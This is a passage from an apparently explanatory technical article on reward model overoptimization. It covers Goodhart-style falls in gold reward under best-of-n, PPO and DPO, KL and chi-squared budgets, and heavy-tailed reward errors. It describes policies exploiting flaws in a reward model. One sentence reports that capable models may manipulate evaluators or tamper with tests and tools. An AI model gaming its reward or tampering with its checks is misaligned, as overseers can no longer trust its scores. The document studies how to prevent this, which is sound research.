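The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy gain that is real. If the noise varies as much as the quality, the share is one half, and a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. If the noise has a third of the quality's variance, the share is three quarters. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.

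Under this formula, the gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises. The measured gold rewards do fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or another type of failure is present.

Their reading of $\alpha$ follows from the linear part of the curves. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and without the $\beta$ term the gold reward would too, with slope $\alpha$. The difference between the two slopes measures regressional failure, so a high $\alpha$ means little of it. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$, and the gold reward follows the illustrative best-of-n curve. At the peak, where $d = 2.5$, the proxy reward is 3.0 and the gold reward is 0.75. On this reading, noise accounts for 1.5 of the 2.25 gap and extremal failure for the other 0.75.

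Causal failure, in which the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without causing it, should look much like noise in these curves. The $\beta$ term makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute this term mostly to extremal failure, because the policy's responses move further from the reward model's training data as optimization continues. They compare this with a theoretical model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the things that matter and optimizing it can cause unlimited harm.

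The experiments do not test this neat interpretation. When the paper's first author announced the work on a forum as leogao, a commenter objected that there was no reason for Goodhart effects to be "so neatly seperable". Gao and colleagues partly agreed, replying that noise that meets the conditions of their formula can be separated cleanly but that "the rest is a bit blurry".

Even the difference between the proxy and gold slopes is a doubtful measure of regressional failure in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, because the paper rescales the proxy scores to match the gold model. In the example with equal variances, a raw proxy gain of 1 corresponds to a gold gain of 0.5, so rescaling would roughly halve the proxy scores. The two slopes would then nearly coincide, and their difference would show almost no regressional failure even though half of the raw gain was noise. A large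 difference that remains after rescaling probably has another cause.

A further problem with the reinforcement learning formula is that its $\alpha$ is the gold reward at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero, rather than a slope at the origin. That point depends on the unit of KL divergence. If the coefficients are 1.0 and 0.4 and the proxy slope is 1.5 with KL divergence in nats, $\alpha$ is 67% of the proxy slope. Converting the same curves to bits raises this to 72%, so the ratio can't measure the amount of noise in a reward model, which doesn't depend on the unit.

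Random noise can also contribute to the $\beta$ term. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal true quality plus independent error. When the error has light tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare, and quality has no upper limit, selecting harder for proxy reward raises average quality without limit. When the error has much heavier tails than quality does, an extremely high proxy reward almost always comes from a huge error, so average quality returns to the initial policy's level as selection gets harder. The gold reward then rises and falls, and a fitted curve would have a positive $\beta$ even though the proxy's only flaw is random noise.

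But independent noise can't push the gold reward below its starting point. As long as selection favours higher proxy scores, as best-of-n sampling always does, a better response is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. If the selected responses are worse on average than the initial policy's, the proxy's errors must depend on quality. The garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got at about 250 nats look like an example.

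Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice and found little sign of them. When they scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores were approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the initial policy but would gain less than 0.03 in reward. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. They also think real errors are probably not independent of quality. Dependent errors are therefore a more likely explanation for the falling gold rewards than heavy-tailed noise. This fits the extremal reading of $\beta$ reasonably well but doesn't show that $\beta$ measures only extremal effects.

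### A geometric account of the fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how optimizing a proxy reward can improve a policy's true reward at first and later reduce it. The paper studies decision problems with a finite number of states and actions, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving a policy in that direction increases its average reward at a constant rate.

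An optimizer starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the optimizer hits a face and turns to move along it in whichever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction may reduce the true reward.

For example, suppose that a policy can change only the accuracy and the padding of its answers, both starting at zero. Accuracy can rise to 1 and padding to 2. The proxy is twice the accuracy plus the padding, while the true reward is twice the accuracy minus the padding. The steepest path adds two units of accuracy for each unit of padding. When accuracy reaches its maximum, padding is at 0.5, the proxy is at 2.5 and the true reward is at 1.5. From then on, only padding can increase the proxy. When padding reaches 2, the proxy has risen to 4 and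 the true reward has fallen back to zero. The true reward fell because accuracy could rise no further, even though the proxy's formula and its angle to the true reward stayed the same.

The path usually hits several faces, and the true reward can start falling at each turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's rate of gain also drops along the way, which makes a turn that lowers the true reward more likely late in optimization. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes such a turn less likely.

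"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. The experiments used grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, with proxies that ranged from nearly identical to the true reward to unrelated to it. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. This percentage depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often language model training would go wrong. It does show that optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward peak and then fall.

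The geometry also provides a stopping rule. Someone who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop optimizing as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold set by that angle. This prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment. But the rule requires stopping as soon as any reward function within that angle would start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

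Neither fitted formula follows from this account. Karwowski and colleagues measure optimization by the strength of a regularization term rather than by KL divergence, and their idealized paths have sharp corners, while the curves for language models are smooth. Averaging over many prompts might smooth the corners, but they do not derive a curve that way.

### What theory says about the formulas

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to explain why there is only one peak. Their main theorem covers a class of sampling methods that includes best-of-n. As n grows, the true reward changes direction at most once, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

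They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Let $u$ be a response's proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and suppose its true reward is $20u - 40u^2 + 23u^3$. The average true reward is then 2.42 at n = 1, 2.53 at n = 2, 2.47 at n = 5 and 2.92 at n = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if the true reward, averaged over responses of the same proxy rank, changes direction at most once as the rank increases. This condition is plausible for an average over many prompts but can fail for a single prompt. The gold reward in the riddle about holes and water also changed direction twice.

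A single peak doesn't determine the formula, since many curves have one. Mroueh comes closer to the formula with an upper bound on the gold reward that subtracts a multiple of a KL divergence from a square-root term. The bound resembles $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, but its two terms use the divergences of different policies, one optimized for the proxy reward and the other for the gold reward. Mroueh also assumes rather than derives that the proxy overestimates more as the policy moves away from the initial policy. The bound helps explain why the gold reward can fall but doesn't predict the shape of the fall.

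There is a simple case in which the parabola comes out exactly. Suppose that proxy scores $z$ under the initial policy follow a standard normal distribution, and that responses with score $z$ have an average gold reward of $az - b(z^2 - 1)$, which bends downwards at high scores. The policy with the highest proxy reward for its KL divergence shifts the whole distribution of $z$ upwards by $\sqrt{2}\,d$. Its average gold reward is

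$$\sqrt{2}\,a\,d - 2b\,d^2$$

which is the best-of-n formula with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,a$ and $\beta = 2b$. This policy, though, is the one that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it optimized perfectly. In this case, then, ideal reinforcement learning would follow the parabola and not the logarithmic curve.

The logarithm may therefore reflect how PPO uses up KL divergence as much as errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues' plots of gold reward against proxy reward, which leave out KL divergence, support this. The curves for the two methods looked much more alike in these plots, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

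*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives the exact relationship between KL divergence and true reward for a problem with a finite list of responses, each with its own estimated reward. The relationship includes overoptimization, but it depends on the individual estimates and does not reduce to two coefficients. Aouad and colleagues claim that their bounds precisely explain the square-root law of 2022, but the bounds explain only the rising part of the curve. They also prove that the amount of preference data sets a second upper bound on the gain. But in the construction they use to show that the bounds are nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, so the gold reward levels off in their theory, whereas it declines in the measured curves.

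None of these papers derives $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, and there still seems to be no published derivation. Gao suspected in 2022 that there were deeper theoretical reasons for both formulas. For now, the evidence for the logarithmic formula is its fit to a set of PPO runs, so a developer who uses a different algorithm or different settings has no theoretical reason to expect the same curve.

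## Setting a limit on optimization

A fitted curve shows where the gold reward peaks. Developers can use the KL divergence at the peak to set a KL budget, which is the furthest they let a training run or sampling procedure move from the initial policy. It makes sense to set the budget a little below the estimated peak, because undershooting the peak loses less gold reward than overshooting it by the same factor. This is true of the illustrative reinforcement learning curve with α = 1.0 and β = 0.4, which peaks at about 20 nats.

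| KL divergence at which training stops | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 nats | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 nats | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 nats | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 nats | 1.11 | 62% |

Missing this peak by a factor of two in either direction reduces the reward by less than 8%, while missing it by a factor of four reduces the reward by 15% on the low side and 38% on the high side.

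In April 2022, OpenAI reported a turning point at about 10 nats of divergence for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization, which served as an informal limit on optimization. OpenAI hoped that better reward models and training would allow much larger divergences, so later projects have no reason to treat the figure as a constant. The right limit also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on.

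A divergence limit chosen for a small policy may also work for a larger one. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Two sizes are weak evidence that this holds generally, but if it does, developers can measure the curve on a small policy and apply the resulting limit to a larger one.

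### Enforcing the budget

With early stopping, developers train without a penalty, use the policy's own samples to estimate the divergence at intervals, and keep the last saved policy within the budget. The divergence of an unpenalized run grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that reaches 5 nats after 100 steps will be near 20 after 200. Developers therefore need to estimate the divergence more often later in training.

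A KL penalty makes the policy settle at a certain distance instead. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and enough training, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

so each response's probability grows exponentially with its score. If scores under the initial policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, this policy's divergence is $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$. With $\sigma = 1$, a penalty strength of 0.5 gives 2 nats and a strength of 0.22 gives about 10.

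Under this formula, a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out produces four times the divergence at the same $\lambda$, so reusing another project's $\lambda$ doesn't reproduce its divergence budget. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often avoid this problem by adjusting $\lambda$ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

For best-of-n sampling, a budget of $K$ nats caps n at about $e^{K+1}$, which is 54 samples for 3 nats and about 400 for 5. This cap applies to each prompt separately, whereas early stopping and penalties normally control only the average over prompts. With those methods, a policy with an average divergence of 10 nats could be 2 nats from the initial policy on nine prompts out of ten and 82 nats away on the tenth.

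### Does a penalty improve on early stopping?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward a policy achieved at a given KL distance from its starting point. They tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and the gold rewards from all the runs lay on the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, which an unpenalized run would have passed through, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

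At the same divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no higher gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

A commenter on leogao's forum post called this result "pretty shocking". The proxy scores show that a penalty and early stopping produce different policies, even though the gold model rates them about equally. The commenter also argued that the equivalence must fail for very good proxies, because if the proxy nearly matches the gold model, a method that gets more proxy reward per nat must also get more gold reward.

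Gao and colleagues replied that they had no great answer, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence and that the extra steps "do something weird". These steps might exploit the proxy further, in which case the difference would disappear once reward models became good enough.

The penalty would be expected to raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. The ideal penalized policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, whereas an unpenalized run also drifts in ways that don't affect the reward, and nothing in its objective reverses that drift. It is more surprising that the additional proxy reward brought no increase in gold reward.

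This is one of the less certain findings in the 2022 paper. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. On the forum they said they had seen other settings without this behaviour, but had also seen it recur in other environments. Their evidence is that the gold curves overlap on a plot, and they had no data on how similar the policies were.

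PPO also complicates the comparison because it limits how far the policy moves in each round, which makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why. A PPO run without an explicit penalty is therefore still restrained, and an algorithm without PPO's limit might benefit more from a penalty.

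On this evidence, a penalty is mainly a convenience because it makes training settle near the budget instead of exceeding it. However, a small penalty helped in later experiments that combined several reward models.

### Budgets for different methods

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit measured for one method is wrong for the other. A 20-nat limit might suit reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't constrain best-of-n sampling in practice, because it would allow a choice among 1.3 billion responses. A 5-nat limit taken from a best-of-n curve would probably stop reinforcement learning well before its gold reward peaks.

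Best-of-n sampling changes a response's probability only according to its proxy score, so two responses with nearly equal scores keep nearly the same relative odds. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in steps, each starting from the result of the last, and the policy can drift in directions unrelated to the score.

Suppose a typical response involves ten independent choices between two equally good wordings, and the initial policy picks each wording half the time. If training pushes one wording in each pair to 90%, each choice adds 0.37 nats. The policy is then 3.7 nats further from its starting point, but neither the proxy nor the gold reward has changed. A small, well-aimed change can instead alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works well for comparing runs of one method but that researchers should not use it to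 compare methods. OpenAI had made the same point a few months earlier, writing that "not all nats are equal".

The same reasoning applies to changes within a method. If a new learning rate or batch size makes PPO drift more, the gold reward will peak at a larger divergence, and the old budget will be too small.

### Direct preference optimization

Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the formula for the ideal penalized policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

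$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

This means that any policy implies a reward function. DPO puts the implied reward into the usual loss for training reward models, where the constant cancels because only differences between scores matter:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}}|x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{better}}|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{worse}}|x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{worse}}|x)}\right)$$

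Developers can train the policy directly on human comparisons, without sampling new responses. This may not prevent overoptimization, even though there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a team from Stanford and two other American universities trained Pythia models, which are openly available language models, on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of $\lambda$, and three loss functions. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the ones in the dataset, and the team used the policy's win rate in place of the gold reward.

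Loosening the constraint raised the summaries' win rate up to a point and then lowered it. Loosely constrained runs also peaked early, often after about 25% of one pass through the training data. Their win rate fell during the rest of the pass as the divergence kept growing, so a developer who evaluates only the finished model would miss the best version.

The three losses differ in how they treat the margin, the quantity inside the brackets of the DPO formula. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the margin higher. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. IPO (identity preference optimization) targets a margin of 1 and penalizes anything above it. DPO and SLiC overoptimized about equally, while IPO usually stayed closer to the initial policy and was less prone to overoptimization. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model,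 IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

Larger models generally overoptimized less. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point and got worse almost immediately. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implied reward model, so a larger policy also comes with a larger reward model. This may explain the apparent conflict with the 2022 finding that policy size hardly affects the location of the peak.

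The overall hump is more reliable than the details of any one curve. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and small differences between neighbouring points on a curve could be chance. The team also found similar patterns for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

DPO's $\lambda$ comes from a KL penalty, but the loss depends only on the policy's probabilities for responses in the dataset, so it doesn't measure the policy's actual divergence. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the initial policy gives probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. The data compare the first two responses twice, and each wins once. The loss is then lowest when the probabilities of both have changed by the same factor. This is true of the initial policy and also of a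 policy that gives the first two responses 1% each and the third 98%, so the two have the same loss. But the second policy has a KL divergence of 4.4 nats from the initial one and almost always gives a response that nobody judged.

In a small artificial problem with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability could move to many responses outside them.

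Developers need to sample from a DPO policy to find out how far it has moved from the reference model, and they need a separate evaluation to find out whether it has improved. Ordinary training statistics are little help. For DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

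The team suggests that a policy with a tight budget or limited capacity relies more on simple features. They found that response length alone better predicted which responses a policy had made more likely when the model was smaller or the budget was tighter. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

### When a small divergence is not safe

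A KL budget is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. This can fail when the reward model gives extremely high scores to some very rare responses. Suppose that ordinary scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that one response with a probability of one in a billion scores 1,000. Training raises this response's probability to 1% and scales down all the others equally. The divergence is

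$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.161 - 0.010 = 0.151 \text{ nats}$$

The average proxy reward rises by 10. If the scores were normally distributed, no policy could gain more than 0.55 at this distance. But 99% of the responses still come from the original distribution, so the typical response is no better.

No practical budget would prevent this change, because even a policy that always gave the rare response would be only 20.7 nats from the initial one. A penalty doesn't help much either. At any strength below about 48, the ideal penalized policy gives the rare response more than half the time, and strengths that suit ordinary scores are below 1.

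The problem would also be hard to find before training. A sample of 16,000 responses has about one chance in 60,000 of including the rare one, which adds only 0.001 to the variance of the scores. During training, however, developers could detect the problem from the proxy reward, without a gold reward. If the proxy reward rises by much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a divergence of $K$ nats, the scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

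Kwa and colleagues prove that the problem can occur at any divergence, however small, when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any such reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. To construct one, they pick a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. The table shows the resulting divergence for $c = 10$.

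| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | Cost in nats if the tail shrinks as 1/t³ | Cost in nats if the tail shrinks as e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence when the policy targets rarer, higher scores, but with the exponential tail, those scores are so much rarer that the required divergence stays near 10 nats.

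The theorem shows that such policies exist, but many other policies also have high proxy rewards, and which one training finds depends on how it proceeds. Kwa and colleagues still think a fixed KL budget is likely to produce a bad policy when errors are heavy-tailed. They imagine that training can adjust the quality of a policy's ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the budget is used up, the reward can increase only if the exploits become more extreme, which requires reducing divergence elsewhere. When exploits already supply most of the reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses sacrifices less reward than exploiting less often. This argument is informal, and they did not test it by training a policy.

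### The tails of real reward models

The danger depends on whether real reward models have tails like these. Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha on text from a Llama chat model, and the results suggested light tails. They also used Starling and a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The test on the chat model's text matters more because developers don't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

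Random sampling provides little information about one-in-a-billion responses, so the search for high-scoring token sequences is useful. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, compared with −20.7 for the rare response in the example above. Making such a sequence more common would therefore be a very inefficient use of the budget.

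This evidence is reassuring but limited, because it comes from two reward models and one search method that could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences. The paper also notes that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, which would explain the overoptimization measured in 2022 without further assumptions.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a budget safe, because the errors may depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected responses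 approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the better mediocre responses need less noise to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly write that average quality returns to 0.

A reward model with bounded scores rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If developers clip all scores at 5, the rare response adds 0.05 to the average instead of 10. But real stakes are sometimes heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its developers clipped the reward.

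### Replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence

Another remedy is to change how one measures distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$, the factor by which each response has become more likely. Chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

Raising the rare response's probability from one in a billion to 1% multiplies it by ten million and produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a chi-squared divergence of about 500. KL divergence ranks the two policies in the opposite order, at 0.15 nats for the policy with the rare response and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. A chi-squared limit of 500 would allow best-of-1,000 sampling but cap the rare response's probability at 0.07%.

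This measure also leads to a guarantee about the gold reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no quantity's average can rise by more than its standard deviation under the initial policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The tails can be of any kind as long as the standard deviation is finite. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to limit the harm from a proxy that has correlation $r$ with the true reward on the initial policy's responses. If $G$ and $P$ are the gains in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations, then

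$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This holds because the proxy is the sum of $r$ times the true reward and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

If the correlation is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-8 sampling raises the proxy by 1.42 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 3.3, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.42. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when n is about 21. The true reward may well keep rising after that, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

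The guarantee is much too weak for typical reinforcement learning runs. At 10 nats of KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence is at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy would have to gain 21 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement, and a normally distributed proxy can gain at most 4.5 at that distance. The theory supports using chi-squared divergence as a penalty on rare responses, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy improves at the distances developers use.

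Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They trained five policies at each penalty strength and reported the median true reward at the best strength.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
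| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse that occurs without one. This is consistent with the 2022 finding about early stopping, because the unpenalized runs had gone far past any sensible stopping point. The chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that the penalty reaches a higher reward, though its results varied less between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which developers cannot do when human judgement is the true reward.

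Laidlaw and colleagues got their larger improvements on problems with many steps, where they measured distance by the situations a policy ends up in as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the initial policy in its actions, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in actions alone failed to improve on the initial policy, whereas penalizing changes in situations and actions together helped a great deal with either divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

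Chi-squared divergence can also replace the cap on n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n passes a threshold, and they propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that doesn't get worse as n grows. Like best-of-n sampling, it draws and scores many responses, but it then picks one at random so that its choices approximate the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty.

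Under that policy, a response's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and responses below the cutoff get zero probability. Under a KL penalty, the growth is exponential. With a penalty strength of 1, the chi-squared penalty makes the response that scores 1,000 about 1,000 times more likely, raising its probability from one in a billion to one in a million. Under the KL penalty, that response would receive almost all the probability. Drawing more responses brings the method closer to this fixed policy instead of pushing it towards higher scores, so performance doesn't decline as n grows.

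Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, using an openly available reward model. The accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off. Developers using InferenceTimePessimism have to tune a penalty strength instead of n, but additional computation can't turn a reasonable choice of penalty into a bad one.

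No choice of limit can make up for a poor reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the initial policy's responses, and $C$ is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence. With $C = 100$ and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. Halving the reward model's typical error halves this minimum, and no amount of sampling does.

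## Choosing the reward model's size and its data

Developers who want more improvement than their KL budget allows can make the reward model larger or train it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied both in 2022, and later experiments give some idea of how well their results apply to other models.

### Larger reward models

When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, the coefficient β, which controls the later loss of gold reward, fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size. Under reinforcement learning, α barely changed, and a single value fitted the curves for every size. Under best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with size.

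In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at 1 nat. Small and large reward models therefore give similar results early in training and differ only later. A developer who compares them in short runs may see no benefit from the larger one. The table uses made-up coefficients to show what happens at the peak if α stays at 1.0 and β falls by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters in the reward model | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
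|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.45 | 12 nats | 1.53 |
| 30 million | 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| 300 million | 0.35 | 41 nats | 2.24 |
| 3 billion | 0.30 | 106 nats | 3.09 |

Each tenfold increase in size brings a bigger gain than the one before, because the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a straight line eventually reaches β = 0, where the formula has no peak and optimization never does harm. In the 2022 experiment, part of the trend may come from the proxies approaching the size of the gold model they imitate. Human judgement has no parameter count to approach, so the trend could be weaker with human labels.

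InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and some openly available ones now have 70 billion, but size is a poor guide for choosing between models from different developers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the four public reward models it used on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Models with 2 and 3 billion parameters scored 88.4 and 90.9, while one with 8 billion scored 74.5. The trend that Gao and colleagues found applies to models with the same architecture and training data.

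### Larger policies

A larger policy may not need a larger reward model. In the 2022 experiment, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. These results held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

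The larger policy didn't reach its peak sooner, though Gao and colleagues had thought it might, since a more capable model might find the proxy's errors faster. They offer a possible explanation based on the mathematical equivalence between training with a KL penalty and updating a prior belief on new evidence, where the initial policy is the prior. On this view, a larger policy models the human demonstrations more accurately but doesn't search the proxy for errors any harder.

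Two sizes can't settle the question, and some researchers expect the opposite. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis for why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter": weaker policies exploit surface features such as length, while more capable ones manipulate the evaluator or tamper with the tests and tools that produce the reward. The two positions are compatible because the policies of 2022 wrote a single response for a fixed scorer and had no tests or tools to tamper with. Their peaks therefore provide little evidence about policies that can tamper with them.

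A reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another. Razin and colleagues trained policies from the Pythia and Llama families against the same four public reward models, and the one that gave the highest gold reward varied from policy to policy. A developer who measures curves on a small policy should therefore choose one from the same family as the large policy, and still recheck the choice of reward model at full size.

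### A minimum amount of data

Gao and colleagues trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less cleanly with the amount of data than with the proxy's size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. Gao and colleagues checked whether this was because the small datasets gave the proxies too few training steps.

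| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The second and third rows have the same number of training steps, but only the new comparisons helped much. Four passes over the small dataset left the gold reward after optimization unchanged.

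Larger proxies improved faster once they had enough data, but they needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they began to improve. Gao and colleagues say that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and might be an artifact of the setup. The figure of 2,000 probably depends on the setup, because in a 2026 experiment, reward models built on newer language models improved fairly steadily from 600 comparisons upwards.

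Increasing a reward model's size or its data lowers its validation loss. If two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, a developer can pick the cheapest combination of size and data that reaches a target loss, without running any optimization. Gao and colleagues tested this premise by plotting the validation loss of many proxies against the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling, and they describe the result as weak evidence in favour. The proxies all had the same architecture, and one gold model produced all their labels. The test also covers only one amount of optimization, about 5.9 nats, and two proxies that match there could still differ under more optimization.

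### How the KL budget should grow with the data

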